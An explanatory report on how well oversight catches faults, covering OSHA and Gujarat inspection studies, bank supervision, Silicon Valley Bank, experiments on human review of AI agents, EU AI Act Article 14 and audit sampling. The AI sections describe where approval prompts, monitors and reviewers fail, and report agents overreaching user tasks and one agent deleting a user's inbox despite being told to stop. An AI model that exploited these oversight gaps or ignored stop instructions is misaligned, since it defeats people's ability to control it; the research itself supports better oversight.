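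Regulators can get most of the gain without machine learning. Conversable Economist points out that injury rates vary from year to year, so a firm that has one bad episode every 20 years can land on OSHA's list after it has fixed the problem. Regulators can filter out much of this noise by using four years of records, and such a rule is easier to explain to the firms they inspect than a machine-learning model.

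These gains are estimates, as OSHA never tried the alternative rules. Two checks support them. Models built only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 also picked out good targets on the later lists, so OSHA could have used this method at the time. The models also predicted injuries about equally well at listed workplaces outside the lottery. But all the data come from workplaces that OSHA had already listed for their high injury rates, so the study provides little evidence about small firms or firms with good records.

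### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

Extra inspections achieved little in the Indian state of Gujarat when they were assigned at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial run with the state's pollution regulator at 960 industrial plants. The regulator inspected half of the plants twice as often as usual and assigned the extra visits at random. The other half received only the usual inspections, and officials chose which plants to visit. The plants with extra inspections complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the rest.

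This result is unlikely to be due to officials taking the extra visits less seriously, because those who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from plants in the treatment group. Duflo and colleagues also found in the records that officials treated plants in the two groups alike when their readings were the same.

Duflo and colleagues think the reason was poor targeting. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Officials concentrated on plants they expected to be dirty. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest could get ten. The researchers fitted a model to the trial's data and estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

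Extreme violators matter so much because Gujarat's regulator often let smaller breaches pass. In the year before the trial, inspectors took pollution readings at about 42% of the plants and found at least one reading over the limit at roughly six in seven of those. The regulator's main penalty was to close a plant or cut off its water or electricity, but it issued only one closure order for every 13 plants. At a typical decision point during the trial, officials took no further action in about 85% of cases when the last reading was within the limit, and in about 70% when it was more than five times the limit. An extra visit to a plant slightly over the limit would therefore seldom lead to further action.

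Officials' own inspections also included follow-up visits. They inspected one plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more inspections they ordered it to close again in May. They let it reopen in June, after it changed its production process and an inspector returned. With a random schedule, follow-up visits would be unlikely to happen at the right times.

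The results from Gujarat and the United States are compatible. The American lotteries drew from high-hazard industries or from lists of workplaces with high injury rates, so even a randomly chosen site usually had many problems to fix. In both countries, regulators get more from inspections when they use what they already know about the sites. Officials in the Gujarat study had poor information about pollution, so they could have done even better with more accurate measurements.

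### What random checks add to targeting

Even if targeted inspections prevent more harm, a regulator that stopped making random ones would learn only about the kinds of site it already suspects.

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 workplaces, has time for 500 inspections and recognises every fault it sees. Its targeting rule marks 1,000 workplaces as risky, and 200 of these are faulty. Of the other 9,000, 360 are faulty. If the regulator inspects only risky workplaces, it will find about 100 faulty ones. If it chooses from all 10,000 at random, it will find about 28. Targeting is clearly better, but the regulator sees only that one in five of the workplaces it inspects is faulty, and can't know that almost two thirds of the faulty workplaces are in the group it never visits.

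If the regulator moved 100 of the inspections to randomly chosen workplaces in the other group, it would find about four faults there, but its overall total would fall from 100 to 84. It would also get a rough estimate of how many faults its rule misses. If the four faulty workplaces have something in common, the regulator could use that to improve the rule.

OSHA's injury-rate rule probably missed dangerous workplaces. Adam Finkel, a former director of health standards at the agency, argues in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that the rule sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms and missed firms that under-reported injuries or whose hazards had not yet hurt anyone. Exposure to a toxic substance, for example, may cause no recorded injury for years. Finkel and colleagues found another promising warning sign in environmental records. Judged by OSHA's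 penalties, workplaces that often broke environmental rules had safety problems over five times as severe as workplaces the environmental regulator had never inspected. But this comparison covers only workplaces that OSHA had visited, many of them after a complaint or accident. Random inspections would show whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

Random selection also makes it possible to measure whether inspections work. Without OSHA's lottery, Johnson and colleagues would have had no comparable group of uninspected workplaces, and could not have distinguished workplaces that respond to inspections from those that were improving anyway. A regulator that replaced the lottery with their model would lose the data it needs to keep the model up to date. It could avoid this by using the model to draw up a list and then choosing workplaces from it at random, although it would lose some of the gain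 from targeting.

### Gaming a known rule

Firms that know how a regulator chooses whom to inspect can try to avoid inspection without becoming safer. If the rule uses reported injuries, they can report fewer. If it has a cutoff, they can aim to stay just below it. They can also reduce the risks the rule measures and neglect others.

Johnson and colleagues looked for signs of this around OSHA's cutoffs. Crossing the cutoff for the primary list raised a workplace's chance of an inspection by 31 percentage points, so managers had a reason to keep their reported rate below it. If many had done so, unusually many workplaces would have reported rates just under the cutoff. The researchers found no such cluster.

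The programme was hard to game. The 2008 primary list, for example, used injury rates from 2006, and the cutoffs changed from year to year, so a manager filling in the 2006 figures could not know how low a rate would keep the workplace off the list. OSHA also audited a random sample of the injury reports and imposed large fines for false ones. It did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced. This secrecy may help explain why uninspected workplaces above the cutoff became no safer than those below it.

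A fixed, published rule would be easier for firms to game, even if it picked better targets on past data. The estimates of 1.9 to 2.2 times as many injuries averted assume that firms would not change their behaviour or their reports in response. That is reasonable for a small change to an obscure programme, but less so for a rule that firms can look up and plan around. If firms understood that inspectors were targeting by responsiveness, some might also ignore inspections in order to get fewer of them, because a firm that never responded would look like a poor use of an inspector's time.

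Making some inspections random limits what firms can gain from gaming the targeting, since a firm that stays off the target list can still be inspected. Conversable Economist also recommends keeping some inspections random, though it does not object to firms expecting an inspector if they have had bad records over several years.

### Bank supervisors' time

Bank supervisors meet frequently with the managers of large banks and read the banks' internal reports, so these banks differ in how much of supervisors' time they get rather than in whether they get any. The effect of that time is hard to measure because supervisors spend more of it on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful.

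Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the structure of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, and staff in each district focus most on its largest banks. The third-largest bank in one district will therefore get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks tenth in another, for reasons that have little to do with how risky either bank is. A bank among the top five in its district gets 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a similar-sized bank outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog.

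Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts. At the top-ranked banks, the share of loans on which borrowers had fallen behind was roughly 15% to 25% lower. These banks were about as profitable as their matches and grew about as fast, but their earnings were much steadier. The researchers estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings, which makes a bank safer by about as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

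Most of the benefit appears during downturns. Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020) follows the two groups from 1991 to 2014 and finds that the difference in their loan performance was largest during recessions. A regulator that judged its supervisors by results in calm years could easily conclude that it had too many. Consumer loans showed no clear difference even in downturns. Banks make these loans largely by credit score, so supervisors have less room to improve them.

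This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery would be, because the largest banks in a district may face less competition or have more to lose from a failure, and either could make them more cautious. Hirtle and colleagues tried to control for such differences but say they cannot rule them out. They support their interpretation with other research, which found that banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed. None of this research shows which part of the supervisors' work makes the difference, or how many serious weaknesses supervisors miss.

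### Silicon Valley Bank

Time spent examining a bank helps only if supervisors make the bank act on what they find. When Federal Reserve supervisors see a weakness, they usually issue a confidential finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a more urgent version. The bank then proposes a plan to fix the problem, and supervisors track its progress. If the bank is too slow, they can take formal enforcement action, including fines and limits on growth.

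Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had 31 such findings open when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review that April. The review mainly blames the bank's board and managers, but it also concludes that supervisors did not grasp how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and did too little to make it fix the ones they had found.

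The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Supervisors noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed first. They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that would have committed the bank to fix a wider set of problems, but never delivered it. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

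The review attributes the delay partly to a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and sought consensus before acting, and also to a shift in policy after 2018 towards lighter rules and less assertive supervision. Some caution is understandable, since forcing a sound bank to sell its bonds or stop growing does real damage. But supervisors had already seen the interest-rate problem in three successive examinations and would have learned little from a fourth.

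## How much do people catch when they review AI agents?

Researchers can directly measure how often people catch an AI agent's faults by planting faults and checking whether reviewers notice them, which researchers who study boards or regulators can't do. The detection rates measured so far range from about 5% to about 76%, depending on how rare the faults are, what the reviewer sees and how many requests the reviewer has already seen.

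### One dangerous command

In the largest of these experiments, published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

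Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI monitor blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its block rate did not change with session length.

The testers would have added almost nothing to the monitor, which blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 commands on its own. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands may have been harder for people to recognise too, though six cases are too few to be sure.

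The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the test environment. Developers may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a developer with a deadline may have more reason to hurry than a paid tester. It is hard to say whether developers would be more careful overall.

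The fall from 17% to 5% could also have causes other than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, that would account for some of the difference.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its announcement does not report how many harmless commands the monitor or the testers blocked. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. This weakens the comparison between the monitor and the testers, but the 13.6% does not depend on how good the monitor is.

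Data from real projects show a similar pattern. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

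Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents that year, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He also pointed out that the monitor still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers do much better in some other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

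The conditions were easier than in Anthropic's experiment. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Participants spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, so they had little time to form a habit. Some approvals were probably not mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but harmless.

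Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval prompt matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

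Eighty volunteers each judged 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs. Those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Those shown the exact details of the action refused 57%, and those also shown the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps refused 68%. The last design presented the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of what the action would do, and its users refused 76%. Each design had only 20 users, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

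Better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the last design. For a developer who answers 200 prompts a day, the difference would add up to almost an hour. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8% to 14%.

Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when unsafe requests are rare. Their figures therefore show roughly how well people can do when they expect unsafe requests and have the facts they need. Anthropic's 13.6% is probably closer to what happens when one dangerous request appears among many routine ones.

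Differences in what users see may also help explain why, in Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes contain much more information.

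The contrast shows that users are willing to say no to an agent, and that they do so more often when the question is about the direction of the work. But the 39% and 3% rejection rates don't measure how many bad plans or commands users catch. A user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and a careful user may reject few commands because most are harmless.

Many users also turn off the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users refused 13.6% of the ones they saw, the overall catch rate would be about 10% (0.75 × 0.136). Users probably see fewer commands than this assumes, because nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let almost any code run without a prompt.

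Skipping permission prompts has led to damage. Among 290 reports of agents mishandling files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. Another category, with 31 reports, covers prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside that file.

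### Faults in finished code

A developer who does not want to check every step can check the finished work instead. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people do this. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a requirement.

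Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 misses, participants checked the code in some way beyond the compulsory automatic checks. In 23 of these, they only did something general, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its work. In 35 cases, they ran a test or gathered other evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of these, they did not notice what the evidence meant, and in four more they noticed the defect but did not fix it.

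One task shows why general checks often fail. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might miss this, and so might a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero. To catch the defect, the reviewer had to think that the code might mishandle refunds.

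Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding and repairing a defect both take time, so the difference does not show that participants would have resolved the defects they missed if they had spent another five minutes. Success also rose with skill, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

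Seeing the agent fail may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also found no overall difference between silent defects before and after a visible failure.

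Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had worked. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, because they chose better checks and understood the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so it remained a poor guide to whether the code was right.

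*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom also treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. This shortcut saves time when the tests cover everything that matters, but the tests in the experiment did not cover the silent defects.

### From approving steps to interrupting

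As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

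Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The low refusal rate in its later experiment supports this argument, although Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents work for longer.

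The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that experienced users catch more. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, even where they could otherwise have refused a prompt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The data do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or let pass.

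People also appear to be less involved in more complex work. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models took actions, people were involved in some way in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to estimate these figures, and warns that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

Interrupting an agent works only if the person notices in time and the agent obeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, but at that rate a million actions would include 8,000 that a later interruption could not undo.

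### Why reviewers stop looking

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to a signal after seeing it many times without consequence. It fits the drop in refusals over a session. It also fits the accounts of developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure more than trust in the agent.

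Habituation is partly a sensible response to how rare the dangers are. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful reading takes 33 seconds. A user who reads every prompt carefully will spend about nine hours reading for each dangerous one, and may still approve it. Few people would keep this up when almost every prompt is harmless.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A developer who accepts faulty code because the agent's explanation sounds convincing, or because the automatic checks passed, may be showing this bias even on the first task of the day. Cutting the number of prompts should reduce habituation, but it would do little for someone who believes that a passing test proves the code is correct.

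Over longer periods, reviewers may also lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practices and knows about what it is doing. Yet the operator still has to take over when the machine fails, often in an unusual situation that requires more skill than routine work.

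### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who spend their days approving an agent's work do less of the thinking that maintains their judgement, and newcomers may never learn the task well enough to judge it. Developers may make this worse by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make faults even harder to notice.

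There is still little direct evidence of lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of losing focus, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants who often used agents caught about as many silent defects as those who seldom did, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Better programmers did catch more, so if years of delegating to agents weaken people's programming skills, their ability to review will probably suffer too.

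One reply is that poor tools cause the problem and better ones will solve it. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this, since people refused far more unsafe requests when they could see the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily a compromised agent could deceive 303 people, and recommends warnings that interrupt the user and facts that are quick to check.

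Other redesigns have had disappointing results. Yan let some participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could always allow it, never allow it or have the agent ask each time. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who were asked to approve each action. The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that the agent asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test why they approved so much.

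*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read ordinary lists and summaries of an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues note that the paper's redesigned display helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because even a good explanation needs an alert and competent reader. They also propose that agents finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, and that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. Some of these measures resemble long-standing practice in other high-risk jobs, but it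 is still unclear how much they would raise the catch rate for AI agents.

### What EU law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

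These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents website, they will now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Ordinary coding agents are on neither list, but an AI agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk.

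Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a company could meet it by having someone watch the system and intervene when needed. It also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this approach because the bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions in which people use it, which the Act does not adequately address. Dissanayake's participants knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, and still handed over faulty code in 43 of 71 cases. The Act requires oversight to be effective, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not make companies measure how much their overseers catch.

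## What can checking a sample show?

An overseer who checks 300 of an AI agent's 100,000 actions will miss nearly all of the faulty ones. But if the overseer picks the 300 at random, the sample still gives a fair idea of how common faults are among the other 99,700. Financial auditors depend on this because they cannot check every transaction at a large company, and their standards include guidance on drawing conclusions from a small share of them.

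### The chance of finding at least one fault

Let p be the base rate, the share of all cases that are faulty, and suppose for now that the overseer recognises every fault. A case drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independently drawn cases are all sound is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of cases are faulty, 100 checks have only a 63% chance of finding a fault (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63). An overseer who wants a 95% chance needs a sample large enough to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05, which means

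n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

Rounded up, this gives 59 cases at a base rate of 5%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. When faults are ten times rarer, the sample has to be about ten times larger.

The formula leaves out the size of the population because it assumes that the overseer could draw the same case twice. In practice overseers don't repeat cases, so each sound case they set aside makes the next draw slightly more likely to be faulty. This noticeably improves the odds of finding a fault only when the sample is a large part of the population. At a 5% base rate, 59 checks have a 97% chance of finding a fault among 200 cases, 96% among 1,000 and 95% among a million.

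The number of faults an overseer catches depends on coverage, the share of cases it checks, but how precisely it can estimate the fault rate depends on the size of the sample. An inspectorate that visited 5,000 of 10 million workplaces at random would cover 0.05% of them and miss almost every faulty one, yet it could estimate the share of faulty workplaces to within about 1.4 percentage points.

### The rule of three

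Often an overseer finds no faults in a sample and wants to know how common faults could still be. Solving the same equation for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. The rule works well for samples of more than 30.

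*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of heart-monitoring beds and starts putting low-risk patients on ordinary wards. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3%, a run of 100 patients without a cardiac arrest would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital knew beforehand.

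*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use such prior knowledge, because a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to poor decisions when it is used in later calculations. Suppose an overseer's records of similar cases carry as much weight as 500 checks with one fault. After 60 more checks with no faults, the best estimate is about one fault in 560 cases, or 0.18%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5%. In 10,000 cases, the estimate means about 18 faults, while the upper limit means as many as 500. An overseer who hired enough reviewers to deal with 500 faults would probably waste most of the reviewers' time. But old records can mislead if the AI agent now runs on a different model, and then the rule of three is safer because it uses only the new checks.

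### When the reviewer misses faults

So far the overseer has recognised every fault. If the detection rate is d, a random check reveals a fault with probability p × d, so p × d replaces p in the formula. The sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault is then:

| Base rate | Detection rate 100% | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 440 |
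| 1% | 299 | 598 | about 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | about 22,000 |

In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. A reviewer who catches problems at that rate and finds none in 299 actions can rule out only a problem rate above about 7% (3 ÷ (299 × 0.136) = 0.074). With perfect detection, the same sample would rule out anything above 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises researchers who find no side effects in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, as well as how many patients took part.

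Some faults have a detection rate of zero, so no sample is large enough to find them. For example, an auditor can ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe according to its books, but this won't reveal a debt that the company left out. The example comes from *AS 2315*, the US audit sampling standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. The standard distinguishes sampling risk, the risk that the sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which includes choosing the wrong test and overlooking an error in a document. A larger sample reduces only the sampling risk.

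### How financial auditors sample

Most other countries base their rules on an international standard, ISA 530. Britain's Financial Reporting Council last updated its edition, *ISA (UK) 530*, in September 2025. Under both ISA 530 and AS 2315, auditors may design a sample using either statistical methods or their own judgement.

When auditors test a company's controls, such as a rule that two people must sign each large payment, they first set a tolerable rate of deviations. AS 2315 suggests 5% or less if the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control, and perhaps 10% or more if other evidence supports it. In the standard's example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items can conclude that the true rate is probably below 5%, which agrees with the 59 in the table. With two or more deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% would be unacceptably high.

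If an auditor finds one deviation in a sample of 60, they can't conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. At a true rate of 5%, a sample that size would contain no more than one deviation about 19% of the time. To allow for one deviation, the auditor needs a sample of 93.

When auditors test the amounts in an account, they set a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest total error they will accept, and estimate the total error from a sample. AS 2315 describes an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement for the whole account is $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the account would fail.

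A simple random sample works poorly when a few items make up most of an account's value. If a company has 20 contracts worth over $1 million each and 5,000 small invoices, a random sample of 60 has a 79% chance of including none of the large contracts. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, such as one larger than the tolerable misstatement, and sample only from the rest.

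Auditors can also use stratified sampling, in which they divide the remaining items into groups, often by value, and draw a separate sample from each. Items within a group vary less, so the auditor can check fewer of them without taking more risk, according to the ISA 530 appendix quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*.

Monetary-unit sampling selects individual dollars instead of invoices. The auditor lines up all the items in an account, picks a random starting dollar, selects further dollars at a fixed interval, and checks every item that contains a selected dollar. For a $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, an interval of about $16,667 gives 60 selections. Any item at least as large as the interval is certain to be checked, while a $500 invoice has a 3% chance. The formula for finding a fault still applies, but p is now the share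 of dollars that are wrong rather than the share of invoices.

This method is better at finding overstated amounts than understated ones. A debt of $100,000 that the company recorded as $100 has almost no chance of selection, and an unrecorded debt has none. AS 2315 suggests looking for unrecorded sales by sampling from shipping documents and checking whether each shipment appears in the accounts. The overseer of an AI purchasing agent would face the same problem, because a sample from the agent's list of orders cannot include an order the agent failed to record.

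### The audit risk model

A sample is only one of several safeguards against a false set of accounts. AS 2315 combines them in a simple model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

AR, the audit risk, is the chance that a serious misstatement gets past every safeguard. IR is the chance that such a misstatement would occur if the company had no controls, and CR is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it. AP is the chance that the auditor's broader checks, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, miss it. TD is the chance that the detailed test of a sample misses it too.

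An auditor can use the model to decide how thorough the sample must be. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and thinks that controls would miss half of serious misstatements and the broader checks would miss 30%. The sample can then have up to a 33% chance of missing a serious misstatement (0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3)). If the tolerable misstatement is 5% of the account's value, the auditor needs to sample 22 items, instead of the 59 needed if the sample alone had to keep the risk to 5%.

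The saving depends on the auditor being right about the controls. If the controls stop no errors, the true audit risk in this example is 10%, twice what the auditor intended. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a similar mistake. Deloitte relied on controls when it chose the size of a revenue sample for one client, but it had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the client used to record revenue in some business units. The sample was therefore too small.

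Multiplying the risks also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A finance director who overrides the controls may also adjust the figures to look normal next to last year's, so that both safeguards fail together. Layered checks on AI agents can have the same problem. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers did worse on the commands that the AI monitor missed than on those it blocked.

### What inspectors find in auditors' work

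AS 2315 assumes that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. The PCAOB's own inspections give reason to doubt this. Its inspectors review finished audits and look for cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates that, across all inspected firms, 39% of the audits reviewed in 2024 had such a deficiency, down from 46% in 2023.

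The largest firms do better. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a combined rate of 8% for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms.

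A deficiency rate of 8% means that inspectors found the auditors had not done enough work in 8% of the audits they inspected. It does not show how many accounts are wrong or what share of errors auditors catch, since accounts can be correct even if nobody checked them properly. Inspectors usually cannot tell whether the accounts are correct, because they see the auditor's files but not the company's own books. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 involved a restatement of accounts. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) adds that this restatement was unrelated to the inspection.

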